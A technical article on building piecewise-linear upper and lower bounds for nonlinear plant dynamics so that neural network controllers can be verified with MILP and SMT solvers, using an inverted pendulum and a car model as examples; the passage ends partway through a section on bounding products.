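# Piecewise-linear enclosures of nonlinear plant dynamics for verifying learned controllers with MILP and SMT solvers

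## The verification problem and the role of an enclosure

A piecewise-linear enclosure is a pair of functions built from straight pieces, one never above a given nonlinear function and the other never below it. Engineers use enclosures to prove that a neural network controls a machine safely. Many neural network verification tools accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, but the equations of motion of most machines contain sines, products and powers. Replacing each nonlinear term with an enclosure lets such a tool search the whole system for unsafe behaviour. If the enclosed system has none, neither does the original. However, the enclosed system has some slack, meaning it can also follow paths that the original cannot. Using more pieces reduces the slack but makes the search take more computation, and any remaining slack carries over into the next time step.

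The machine, called the *plant*, has a state x(t) at each time step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An update function f gives the next state from the current state and a control input. A *learned controller* c is a neural network that maps the state to the control input. Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t)))

Verifying this loop means determining whether every trajectory that starts in a given initial set avoids unsafe states. Simulation cannot prove that they all do, because the set usually contains infinitely many states. Checking the network alone is also not enough, because whether an output is safe depends on the state it moves the plant to.

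### An inverted pendulum

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, a preprint that presents an algorithm of the same name, take an inverted pendulum as their running example. A point mass m sits at the end of a massless rod of length ℓ, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque u. With θ for the angle from upright, the equation of motion is

θ″ = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²)

The benchmark sets m = 0.5, ℓ = 0.5 and g = 1, so that g/ℓ = 2 and the coefficient of the torque is 8. Euler's method turns the differential equation into an update rule by holding the rates of change constant over a short interval, here 0.1. Writing ω for the angular velocity, this gives

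θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 sin θ(t) + 8 u(t)), with u(t) = c(θ(t), ω(t))

The sine term pushes the pendulum away from upright. At θ = 1.1 with no torque, ω grows by about 0.18 in one step, and the controller must apply a torque of about −0.22 to cancel that growth.

The preprint's one-step example misprints the first equation. It sets the new angle to the old angle plus 0.1 times the old *angle*, which would make the angle grow by a tenth at every step regardless of the velocity. The increment should use the velocity, as it does in the preprint's definition of the benchmark.

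The safety property is that θ stays at or above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, starting from any angle between 1 and 1.2 and any angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. (The preprint gives the limit as roughly −15 degrees, but it is nearer −12.4.) The pendulum starts on the positive side of upright, so the property rules out only swinging too far to the negative side. It does not require the controller to raise the pendulum, which with no torque would lean further in the same direction and still satisfy the property. Sidrane and colleagues did train two networks to bring the pendulum upright and keep it there, by imitating a conventional optimal controller. The smaller has two hidden layers of 25 neurons and the larger two of 50. Any proof about these networks concerns the discrete equations above, not the continuous system from which those equations derive.

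### ReLU networks, MILP and SMT

Each hidden neuron of a ReLU network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the function max(z, 0). The neuron is active when z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so the network is piecewise linear. The number of combinations makes verification difficult. Fifty neurons have 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, although many of them correspond to no input. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can send some input from one linearly described set into another. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof, as *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) recounts.

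A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, consists of linear constraints over variables of which some may take any real value and others only whole numbers, usually with a linear quantity to minimise or maximise. The whole-number variables are what let it express a ReLU. Suppose that z is known to lie between l and h, with l ≤ 0 ≤ h. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, write y = max(z, 0) with one binary variable δ and four inequalities:

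y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z and z ≥ 0, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the encoding is exact. A MILP solver typically begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then splits into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 where necessary and discards any infeasible branch.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. It returns either SAT, with values for the variables, or UNSAT. A general-purpose solver might split every ReLU into its two cases at the outset and end up with too many combinations to check. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that postpones most of that splitting. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and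 output to violate the ReLU relation. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it repairs these violations as it goes and splits a ReLU only when it has to. Sidrane and colleagues built their first prototype on Reluplex, then moved to a MILP formulation because it ran faster.

### Asking about a fixed number of steps

Both kinds of solver look for solutions, so a proof of safety has to take the form of a failed search for danger. One writes down the constraints that an unsafe trajectory would satisfy and hopes for UNSAT. For the pendulum at step n, the query asks for states x(0), …, x(n) such that

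- x(0) lies in the initial set;
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t))) for t = 0, …, n − 1;
- θ(n) ≤ −0.2167.

The middle line stands for n copies of the closed-loop constraints, linked through the state. Making these copies is called *unrolling*. If the query returns UNSAT for each n from 1 to 25, the property holds. The exact negation of the property is θ(n) < −0.2167, but MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so the query uses ≤. Including the boundary makes the query easier to satisfy, so an UNSAT answer proves slightly more than necessary. At n = 25, the smaller controller contributes 1,250 ReLU constraints.

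The number of steps is limited both to reduce computation and because the unbounded problem is undecidable. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop with a piecewise-linear plant and a ReLU controller, whether the system eventually reaches a given kind of state. Their proof encodes the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of two real-valued state variables and uses the update function to simulate the machine's moves, so a decision procedure would solve the halting problem. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable. Bounded model checking of software uses a similar limit, and experience there suggests that many faults appear within a few steps of the start.

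### Where the sine gets in the way

Replacing the sine with a variable v(t) = sin θ(t) makes every constraint in the pendulum query linear or a ReLU, except the equation for v itself. A MILP cannot encode that equation exactly. Once its binary variables are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear and their solutions form a polyhedron. A MILP with finitely many binary variables can therefore describe only a finite union of polyhedra, which cannot equal a stretch of the sine curve. Reluplex has the same limitation because it is based on the simplex method. Some solvers accept sines directly, but they scale poorly to the number of ReLUs in a typical controller.

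An enclosure gets round this by giving up the equation. Let e be a function of one variable on an interval D. Two piecewise-linear functions L and U enclose e on D if

L(z) ≤ e(z) ≤ U(z) for every z in D

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states the same condition for functions of several variables, with L and U linear on each cell of a triangulated grid. In the query, the inequalities L(θ(t)) ≤ v(t) ≤ U(θ(t)) replace the equation v(t) = sin θ(t), and a MILP can express both inequalities.

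The initial set of the pendulum gives a small example. Between θ = 1 and θ = 1.2 the sine curve bends downwards, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above. With the coefficients rounded outwards, one segment each is enough:

L(θ) = 0.8414 + 0.4528 (θ − 1)

U(θ) = 0.8913 + 0.4536 (θ − 1.1)

The gap between them is at most 0.0047. Since the update multiplies the sine by 0.2, the enclosure adds less than 0.001 of uncertainty to the angular velocity after one step.

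Sidrane and colleagues call the result a *relational overapproximation*. It is a relation that pairs each state with a set of possible next states, including the true one, whereas the true update is a function that gives each state only one next state. Let T be the set of all pairs (x, x′) with x in the domain and x′ = f(x, c(x)). A relation T̂ overapproximates the closed loop on that domain if T ⊆ T̂. For the pendulum, T̂ contains every pair that satisfies the linear equation for the angle, the exact encoding of the controller, and the equation for the angular velocity with the sine replaced by some v between L(θ) and U(θ).

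### Why UNSAT carries over and SAT does not

Suppose that at each step the functions L and U enclose the sine on an interval that contains every angle the true system can have at that step. Then if the enclosed query for step n is UNSAT, no true trajectory is unsafe at step n.

The proof is by contraposition. Suppose a true trajectory x(0), …, x(n) starts in the initial set and ends in an unsafe state, and let v(t) = sin θ(t) at each step. By the definition of an enclosure, v(t) lies between L(θ(t)) and U(θ(t)). The trajectory also satisfies the linear equations and the ReLU constraints, which the enclosed query leaves unchanged. The trajectory and these values of v therefore solve the enclosed query, so the answer is SAT. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, give the central step for functions of any number of variables: if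 an enclosure contains f, the pair (x, f(x)) must be a solution of the MILP that encodes the enclosure.

An UNSAT answer is a proof only for true trajectories that stay inside the assumed interval. If a trajectory leaves it, the bounds might fail there, or the MILP might exclude the trajectory by restricting θ to the interval. OVERT obtains its intervals one step at a time. It starts from the initial set, computes a box that contains every state the enclosed system can reach next, and builds the next enclosure over that box. Because the enclosed system can reach every state the true system can, each box also contains the true states.

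A SAT answer does not prove that the true system is unsafe, because the solver may choose a value of v other than sin θ. Suppose the pendulum starts at θ = 1 and ω = 0 with no torque, and the query is whether its angular velocity can reach 0.169 after one step. It cannot, since the true value is 0.2 sin 1, or about 0.1683. But the enclosure above allows v to be as large as 0.8459 at θ = 1, which gives 0.1692, so the solver returns SAT with a *spurious* counterexample. The safety of the true system then remains open until someone runs the suspect initial state through the original equations or tightens the bounds. An UNSAT answer proves safety without this follow-up, however loose the bounds are, although loose bounds make such a proof harder to obtain.

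### Approximations without an error bound

An alternative to an enclosure is to fit a piecewise-linear function closely to the sine and put that in the query. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues did this in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018) for a similar pendulum from the OpenAI Gym collection of control tasks. They trained small ReLU networks to imitate the sine and cosine, combined them with the linear parts of the dynamics, and encoded everything as a MILP. In one test, the pendulum began with an angle between π/16 and π/8 and an angular velocity between 0.10 and 0.18, and the query asked whether the velocity could reach 0.20 in one step. The solver returned UNSAT.

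That result is proved for the fitted pendulum and does not transfer to the original equations. The proof above breaks down for them because the query contains the constraint v(t) = N(θ(t)), where N is the fitted network. A true trajectory has v(t) = sin θ(t), which generally differs slightly from N(θ(t)), so the solver did not search the true trajectories and could have missed an unsafe one.

Akintunde and colleagues require the fitted function to have an error of at most some ε, but they do not specify the error measure, giving only the example of the average difference over a representative sample. An average of 0.001 over a thousand sample points allows an error of 1 at one of them and does not limit the error between the points. Akintunde and colleagues also cite the theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The theorem guarantees that a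 good enough network exists, but it does not show that a particular trained network is good enough. They acknowledge that the effect of the approximation grows with the number of steps and requires ever finer approximations.

The fitted model N lacks a worst-case guarantee. If someone proved that N differs from the sine by at most ε everywhere on the interval, then N − ε and N + ε would form an enclosure and the argument would hold. This enclosure would probably be wasteful, since a trained network may have many more pieces than necessary.

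Other early work on closed loops assumed that the plant was piecewise linear. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, start from a plant that switches between linear modes. Akintunde and colleagues (2020) also assume a piecewise-linear plant, remarking that nonlinear ones can be approximated to arbitrary precision. This is reasonable for a plant that really is piecewise linear, but for the pendulum the proof does not cover the error between the model and the equations.

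### Origin of the method

*OVERT* (2019), a paper at a workshop on safe machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations, presented the idea of verifying a learned controller against bounded dynamics in this way. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2022) published the full account of the algorithm, with benchmarks, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) adapted the technique to work backwards from a target set to the states that can lead there. The direct successors are OvertPoly, which Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Polyhedral Enclosures*; FaBRIC (March 2026); and the pair RAIL and CLIPPER (September 2026).

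## Bounding a function of one variable

One segment per bound was enough for the sine between 1 and 1.2 because the interval is short. Over [0, π/2], a single chord from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1) is up to 0.21 below the curve. OVERT therefore gives each bound several segments and places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. The procedure works on functions of one variable, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation.

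### Splitting the domain by curvature

A function is convex where its second derivative is positive, so its graph bends upwards, and concave where its second derivative is negative. Between any two points on the graph of a convex function, the secant (the straight line through those points) lies above the curve, and every tangent lies below it. For a concave function, the secant lies below the curve and the tangents lie above it.

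OVERT splits the domain at the inflection points, where the second derivative changes sign. On a convex piece it builds the upper bound from secants and the lower bound from tangents, and on a concave piece it does the opposite. The user chooses the number of segments n for each piece. The implementation by Sidrane and colleagues can find the convex and concave intervals of sin, cos, exp, log, tanh, c/x, cˣ and xᶜ. Other functions need their own code or a certified root finder.

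Valid bounds are easy to build when the function's curvature is known. Rebennack and Kallrath (2014) point out in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions* that, for an arbitrary continuous function, it is NP-hard even to check that a given piecewise-linear function stays within a given distance of it. The check amounts to finding the global maximum of the distance between the two functions. On a convex piece, a secant lies on or above the curve between its endpoints and a tangent lies on or below the curve, while on a concave piece these positions are reversed.

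At an inflection point, the upper bound switches between secants and tangents, and OVERT makes the two parts meet there. The secants already meet the curve at the ends of their piece, and OVERT requires the outermost two tangents to touch the curve at the ends of theirs. With n = 2, for example, the upper bound on tanh over [−π/2, π/2] follows two secants from (−1.571, −0.917) through (−0.767, −0.645) to the origin, then the tangent y = x up to x = 0.794, and then the tangent at π/2. A bound with a jump at the origin could also be valid, but a continuous bound has a single formula that is convenient to pass to a solver.

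### Placing the secants

Suppose f is convex on [a, b], and let a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ = b be the breakpoints. The area under a straight segment is its width times the average of its end heights, so the area under the whole upper bound is

A = Σ ½ (f(xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ)) (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

The area under f does not depend on the breakpoints, so minimising A also minimises the area between the bound and the curve. Only two terms of the sum contain a given interior breakpoint xᵢ. Differentiating them gives

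∂A/∂xᵢ = ½ [f′(xᵢ)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ₋₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁)]

and setting this to zero gives the condition for the breakpoints:

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

The slope of the curve at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the secant joining its two neighbours. Inserting a breakpoint between two fixed neighbours replaces one long secant with two shorter ones and removes the triangle between them. The triangle's area is half the horizontal distance between the neighbours times the vertical distance from the long secant down to the curve at the breakpoint, so it is greatest where the curve runs parallel to the secant.

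With only one interior breakpoint, this argument shows that the condition gives the true minimum. With more, the neighbouring breakpoints can move too, and Sidrane and colleagues do not prove that a solution is then a minimum, although they report that it appears to be one in practice. The condition can have more than one solution. For example, |x + 1| + |x| + |x − 1| on [−1.5, 1.5] has corners at −1, 0 and 1. Three secants can meet at the first two corners or at the last two, and both choices leave an area of 0.5 between the secants and the function. Rounding the corners slightly, so that the derivative exists, preserves both solutions. If one outer corner is also a little sharper than the other, one solution leaves a larger area but still satisfies the condition.

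OVERT solves the equations numerically, so its breakpoints may be slightly off or may belong to an inferior solution. Either error can loosen the bound but not invalidate it, because OVERT sets the bound's height at each computed xᵢ to f(xᵢ), and a secant between two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them. Only rounding error in the computed heights could make the bound invalid, and OVERT covers this by shifting each bound outwards by a small margin.

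### Placing the tangents

Suppose f is strictly concave, so that tangents form the upper bound, and consider one segment over a fixed interval with midpoint m. The area under any straight line over the interval is its height at m times the width. The tangent at m has height f(m) there, and a tangent at any other point lies strictly above the curve at m, so the area under it is greater. The tangent at m is therefore the single tangent with the least area under it.

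If every segment touches the curve at its own midpoint mᵢ, the area under the bound is Σ f(mᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁). Setting the derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero produces the condition that the tangents on either side of xᵢ have the same height there. The area-optimal bound is thus continuous without any extra requirement. Tangents at α and β cross at

x = [β f′(β) − α f′(α) − f(β) + f(α)] / [f′(β) − f′(α)]

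and OVERT looks for breakpoints at which this formula, with α = mᵢ and β = mᵢ₊₁, returns xᵢ itself. Sidrane and colleagues found a unique minimum in their trials but describe the proof for arbitrary concave functions as open.

The outermost segments are an exception because the joining rule makes them touch the curve at a and b instead of at their midpoints. When n = 2, this applies to both segments.

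With tangents, unlike secants, a misplaced breakpoint makes the bound jump, because neighbouring tangents no longer meet there. Each tangent is still valid on its own interval. OVERT repairs an upper bound by taking the greater of the two heights at the breakpoint xᵢ and redrawing both segments to that point. Neither segment moves down, so the bound remains valid. For a lower bound on a convex function, OVERT takes the lesser height. Suppose the tangents y = x and y = 1 bound the sine on [0, π/2], and the routine returns 0.9 as their breakpoint instead of 1. The tangents have heights 0.9 and 1 there, so the repaired bound passes through (0.9, 1). Its bound error (its largest distance from the curve) is 0.217, compared with 0.159 for the correct breakpoint.

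### Two segments for the sine

The sine is concave on [0, π/2], so secants form its lower bound. With two segments there is one interior breakpoint, and the condition on its slope is

cos x₁ = (sin(π/2) − sin 0) / (π/2) = 2/π

This gives x₁ ≈ 0.881, where the sine is about 0.771. The lower bound runs from (0, 0) through (0.881, 0.771) to (π/2, 1). It is at most 0.042 below the curve on the first segment and 0.055 on the second.

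The upper bound consists of the tangents at 0 (y = x) and π/2 (y = 1). They meet at x = 1, where the error is 1 − sin 1 ≈ 0.159. These are the right-hand halves of the bounds that Sidrane and colleagues give for their pendulum, apart from an outward shift of 0.01. On the left, where the sine is convex, the constructions of the upper and lower bounds are swapped.

The upper bound's error is nearly three times the lower bound's, although each has two segments. The lower bound touches the curve at 0, 0.881 and π/2, while the upper bound touches it only at the two ends, far from its breakpoint. Most of the difference comes from the joining rule. If the two tangents could touch at the midpoints of their segments, they would meet at about 0.880 with a bound error of 0.058, almost the same as for the secants. At 0, an inflection point, the rule at least makes the upper bound continuous. OVERT also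 applies the rule at π/2, where the domain ends and there is nothing to join.

### How the error depends on segment width

A simple law bounds the error of any secant. Let s be the secant of f over an interval [a, b] of width h, and let M be a number that |f″| never exceeds there. Compare the error e = s − f with the parabola

p(x) = ½ M (x − a)(b − x)

Since s is straight, e″ = −f″, while p″ = −M. The functions p − e and p + e therefore have second derivatives f″ − M and −f″ − M, neither of which is ever positive. Both functions are concave and equal zero at a and b, so neither is negative in between. It follows that |e| ≤ p. The parabola peaks at the midpoint, which gives

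|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ M h²/8

Halving the width of a segment thus divides its error bound by four. For the second secant of the sine, M = 1 and h ≈ 0.690, so the bound is 0.060, while the true error is 0.055. For the first secant, the bound is 0.075 and the true error is 0.042. The bound is looser for the first secant because M is the greatest curvature on the segment, and the sine is almost straight near 0.

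The error of a tangent at a distance d from the point of tangency is at most M d²/2, by Taylor's theorem. If the tangent touches the curve at the midpoint of the interval, d is at most h/2 and the bound is again M h²/8. If it touches at an endpoint, d can reach h and the bound is M h²/2, four times as large.

For x² on an interval [a, b] with width h and midpoint m, the secant is above the curve by (x − a)(b − x) = h²/4 − (x − m)², and the tangent at m is below it by (x − m)². The two lines are therefore parallel, with a gap of h²/4 at every point. For x², the area conditions for secants and for midpoint tangents both give equally spaced breakpoints, so the two bounds can share them, and the gap is constant over the whole domain.

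This agrees with numerical results by Kallrath and Rebennack (2014) in *Computing Area-Tight Piece-Wise Linear Overestimators, Underestimators and Tubes for Univariate Functions*. They bounded x² on [−3.5, 3.5] with three segments, so h = 7/3 and h²/4 ≈ 1.361. Their global optimiser found an upper bound with an error of 1.361, and a total area between the upper and lower bounds of 9.528, or 7 × 1.361. The upper bound accounts for two thirds of that area because a secant is close to the curve only near the ends of its interval.

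OVERT's bounds on x² do not have this constant gap, because its outer tangents touch at the ends of the domain. For a domain of width W and n tangents, the points of contact are W/(n − 1) apart and the maximum error is W²/(4(n − 1)²). Tangents at the midpoints of n equal segments would give W²/(4n²). The joining rule therefore multiplies the error by (n/(n − 1))², which is 4 for two tangents but only about 1.2 for ten.

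The law can also place breakpoints without any optimisation. *Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2024) starts from a tolerance τ and a bound d₃ on the third derivative. If |f″| = d₂ at a breakpoint, then |f″| is at most d₂ + d₃h over the next segment of width h, so the secant's error there is at most (d₂ + d₃h)h²/8. Setting this bound equal to τ gives a cubic equation for h. Segments are longer where the curve is flatter. The method is much faster than searching for the longest secant that meets the tolerance, but it needs more breakpoints because it assumes that |f″| grows as fast as d₃ allows.

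### Area or largest error

Minimising area does not in general give the smallest bound error. For the lower bound on the sine, moving the breakpoint from 0.881 to about 0.93 shortens the second segment, where the curve bends more. The largest errors on the two segments become almost equal, and the bound error falls from 0.055 to 0.049, while the area rises by only about 1.5 per cent. A placement that minimises the largest error is called *minimax*.

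With many short segments, the two criteria lead to different spacing. A secant of width h has a maximum error of about |f″|h²/8, and the area between it and the curve is about |f″|h³/12. Minimax placement makes the maximum error equal on every segment, so h is proportional to |f″|^(−1/2), while minimising total area makes h proportional to |f″|^(−1/3). The minimax rule therefore puts more of the segments where the curve bends most. For x², whose second derivative is constant, both rules give equal spacing.

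A single calculation gives both the lower and upper minimax bounds. Rebennack and Kallrath prove that if a piecewise-linear approximation of f has the smallest maximum error δ possible for its number of breakpoints, then lowering it by δ gives a minimax lower bound and raising it by δ gives a minimax upper bound. For the sine, the lower bound with its breakpoint at 0.93 becomes an upper bound when raised by 0.049. Both bounds have a maximum error of 0.049, less than a third of OVERT's 0.159. Shifting does not preserve area-optimality, so area-optimal lower and upper bounds must be calculated separately.

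| Two-segment bound on the sine over [0, π/2] | Breakpoint | Bound error | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, secants with least area (OVERT) | 0.881 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Lower, minimax secants | 0.93 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Upper, tangents at the ends (OVERT) | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.071 |
| Upper, tangents at the midpoints | 0.880 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| Upper, minimax | 0.93 | 0.049 | 0.026 |

One reason to prefer minimax bounds for verification is that a solver looking for a counterexample may use any state in the domain, so a large error at one point can produce a spurious counterexample even if the average error is small. The pendulum's update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so an error of 0.159 in the sine can add as much as 0.032 to the angular velocity in one step, while an error of 0.049 can add as much as 0.010. Minimax bounds have this advantage only if the pendulum can reach angles near the worst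 point. Kallrath and Rebennack expect minimising area to give better results than ignoring tightness, which is weaker than claiming that area is the better criterion. They recommend finding the fewest breakpoints that meet a tolerance, then minimising the largest error with that many breakpoints, and only then minimising the area.

Rebennack and Kallrath's bounds also avoid the looseness that OVERT's joining rule introduces, because they are optimised over the whole domain at once. For an upper bound on the sine over [0, 2π], with two segments on each side of the inflection point at π, OVERT uses the tangents y = x and y = π − x on the concave side, and at π/2 they are 0.571 above the curve. With three segments in total, Rebennack and Kallrath's minimax bound has an error of 0.240 and their area-optimal bound 0.278. OVERT needs a third tangent on the concave side to reduce the error there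 to 0.159. However, optimising over the whole domain was slow. The area-optimal upper bound with five segments took the global solver more than an hour and a half, and the search for one with six ran out of time. OVERT only has to solve a small system of equations for each piece.

### Faster exact methods

Later work in operations research removed most of that overhead by fixing the tolerance and minimising the number of segments. *Piecewise linear bounding of univariate nonlinear functions* (Ngueveu, 2019) allowed the bounds to jump at breakpoints. *LinA* (Codsi, Ngueveu and Gendron, 2025) then proved that a greedy method minimises the number of segments when jumps are allowed. The method makes each segment as long as the tolerance permits and starts the next where it ends. For the lower bound on the sine with a tolerance of 0.05, the first secant can run from 0 to about 0.94, and a second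 covers the rest. OVERT's area-optimal pair exceeds this tolerance and would need a third segment.

If the bound must be continuous, the greedy method can use more segments than necessary, because the longest first segment may end at a height that limits how far the next one can extend. Rebennack and Kallrath give an example in which two segments are enough but the greedy method uses three. This happens only where the curvature changes sign. On a convex or concave piece, the greedy bound is continuous anyway, and binary search finds each segment quickly. Codsi and colleagues also show that handling the pieces separately, as OVERT does, adds at most one segment per inflection point. Splitting the domain therefore adds few segments, and OVERT's use of tangents at the ends adds more.

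Warwicker and Rebennack (2024), in *Efficient continuous piecewise linear regression for linearising univariate non-linear functions*, found an exact method for continuous bounds that was at least 11 times faster than five earlier ones on their test functions. Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe (2026), in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions*, report that LinA now solves all the standard one-variable benchmarks in negligible time. Computing time is therefore no longer a reason to prefer area-optimal bounds, although Akinwande and colleagues still use them in OvertPoly.

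## Bounding products, quotients and functions of several variables

The sine in the pendulum's equation depends on one variable, but many plants also multiply state variables together. One example is a car model that both Sidrane and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues use as a benchmark, the latter under the name *unicycle*. Its state consists of a position (p, q), a heading θ and a speed v. (From here on, v is a speed and not the sine variable of the pendulum query.) With a time step of 0.2, the position follows

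p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.2 v(t) cos θ(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) + 0.2 v(t) sin θ(t)

The controller's two outputs change the heading and the speed, and both enter the dynamics linearly. The car starts with a heading between 2.1 and 2.11 radians and a speed between 1.5 and 1.51. OVERT's secants and tangents alone can enclose cos θ but not v cos θ, because the product has two variables.

### Rewriting an expression

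Before bounding an expression, OVERT breaks it into simple equations by adding auxiliary variables. Sidrane and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. The expression becomes

w₁ = x²

w₂ = w₁ + y

w₃ = log z

w₄ = w₂ − w₃

w₅ = sin w₄

The algorithm recursively splits off the outermost operation, rewrites its operands, and assigns the result to a new variable. It does not split parts that are already linear. The five equations are equivalent to the original expression, so rewriting adds no slack. Slack enters only when OVERT replaces w₁ = x² with L(x) ≤ w₁ ≤ U(x) and bounds the logarithm and the sine in the same way.

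Each enclosure needs a domain, which interval arithmetic can supply by computing the range of each variable from the ranges of the earlier ones. Here w₁ lies in [1, 4], w₂ in [2, 6], w₃ in [0, 0.694] and w₄ in [1.306, 6], so the bounds on the sine must hold over [1.306, 6]. Interval arithmetic can overstate a range when a variable occurs more than once. For example, it gives x − x the range [−1, 1] for x in [1, 2]. The enclosure then covers a wider domain than necessary, which makes it looser but still valid.

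Rewriting the system keeps the problem small. With ten breakpoints for each of the three nonlinear functions, the rewritten system has 30 breakpoints, whereas a grid over x, y and z with ten values per axis has 1,000 points.

Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, use a similar procedure that also allows functions of two variables. The first few variables are the inputs and the last few are the outputs. Each variable after the inputs is either a linear function of any number of earlier ones or a nonlinear function of one or two. In their pendulum example, a more accurate discretisation than Euler's produces a term ω cos θ, which has the same form as the car's. They introduce variables for sin θ, cos θ and ω cos θ, and both outputs are then linear functions of the variables.

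Siefert and colleagues then work with sets instead of inequalities. The *graph* of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. They approximate each graph with straight pieces and thicken the approximation by a bound on its error, so that it contains the true graph. They intersect the thickened graphs one at a time, then discard the intermediate variables. The result is a *hybrid zonotope*, which describes a union of polytopes through linear equations in continuous and two-valued variables. This set therefore contains every true transition.

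Kolmogorov proved that sums and compositions of continuous one-variable functions can express any continuous function on a hypercube. Siefert and colleagues use this theorem to show that the size of the description need only grow polynomially with the number of states. They do not recommend it for constructing models in practice, and a system with four states would require 144 one-variable functions. The car needs far fewer because its nonlinear terms are the sine, the cosine and two products. It remains to bound a product z = xy.

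### Products through logarithms

OVERT turns products and quotients into one-variable functions with the identities

xy = exp(log x + log y) and x/y = exp(log x − log y), for x, y > 0

The car immediately violates the condition, because cos θ is about −0.51 at the start. For products, OVERT first changes variables so that each logarithm has the domain [ξ, 1 + ξ], where ξ is a small positive constant. Suppose x ranges over an interval of width Δx that starts at x₀, and y over one of width Δy that starts at y₀. Let

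x̃ = ξ + (x − x₀)/Δx and ỹ = ξ + (y − y₀)/Δy

With a = x₀ − ξΔx and b = y₀ − ξΔy, expanding the product gives

xy = ay + bx − ab + ΔxΔy exp(log x̃ + log ỹ)

The first three terms are linear, so the two logarithms and the exponential are all that remain to be bounded.

The logarithm is hard to bound when ξ is small, because its slope at ξ is 1/ξ and its second derivative is −1/ξ². The maximum error of a secant of the logarithm depends only on the ratio of its endpoints. A secant from any point to twice that point has a maximum error of 0.060, so a bound with that tolerance needs about seven segments for ξ = 0.01 and ten for ξ = 0.001. Equally spaced breakpoints would require many more segments, because the narrow spacing needed near ξ would apply everywhere.

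With few segments, the bound is poor. For ξ = 0.01 and tangents at the two ends of the domain, the upper bound on the logarithm is 2.12 too high at x̃ ≈ 0.047, which the exponential turns into a factor of more than eight. Even if the exponential were exact, the upper bound on xy could be too high by 0.35 ΔxΔy. A larger ξ flattens the logarithm, but the shifted product x̃ỹ can then reach (1 + ξ)², so the same error in a logarithm can cause a larger error in the product.

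The expansion does not work for quotients, because no linear term can undo a shift of the denominator. If x or y can be negative, one can write x/y as x · (1/y) and bound 1/y as a function of one variable, provided that the range of y excludes zero. Siefert and colleagues do this. For powers they use x^y = exp(y log x), although their table misprints the y in the product as x, giving x^x.

### McCormick's inequalities

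A product can also be bounded directly. Suppose x lies in [x₀, x₁] and y in [y₀, y₁]. Then x − x₀, x₁ − x, y − y₀ and y₁ − y are all nonnegative, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out the four products that pair an x-term with a y-term gives *McCormick's inequalities*:

z ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀

z ≥ x₁y + y₁x − x₁y₁

z ≤ x₀y + y₁x − x₀y₁

z ≤ x₁y + y₀x − x₁y₀

All four are linear, so they need no binary variables. To find their error, let s = (x − x₀)/Δx and t = (y − y₀)/Δy, which both run from 0 to 1. The first plane is below xy by ΔxΔy · st and the second by ΔxΔy · (1 − s)(1 − t). The lower bound is the higher of the two planes, so its error is the smaller of these amounts. The product of st and (1 − s)(1 − t) is s(1 − s) · t(1 − t), which is at most 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4 and the error is at most ΔxΔy/4. The same argument works for the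 upper bound. Both bounds reach this error at the centre of the box, where the gap between them is ΔxΔy/2.

For the car's initial set, Δv is 0.01 and the cosine varies by only 0.0086, so each bound is within 0.000022 of the product. A wider box, with v in [1, 2] and θ in [0, π/3], allows a better comparison of methods. The cosine then lies in [½, 1] and the error can reach 0.125.

Splitting the range of one factor into k equal parts and applying the inequalities to each part reduces the error to ΔxΔy/(4k), so halving the error requires twice as many parts. Splitting one factor is enough because xy is linear in y when x is fixed.

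### A product as a difference of squares

Siefert and colleagues remove the product with the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

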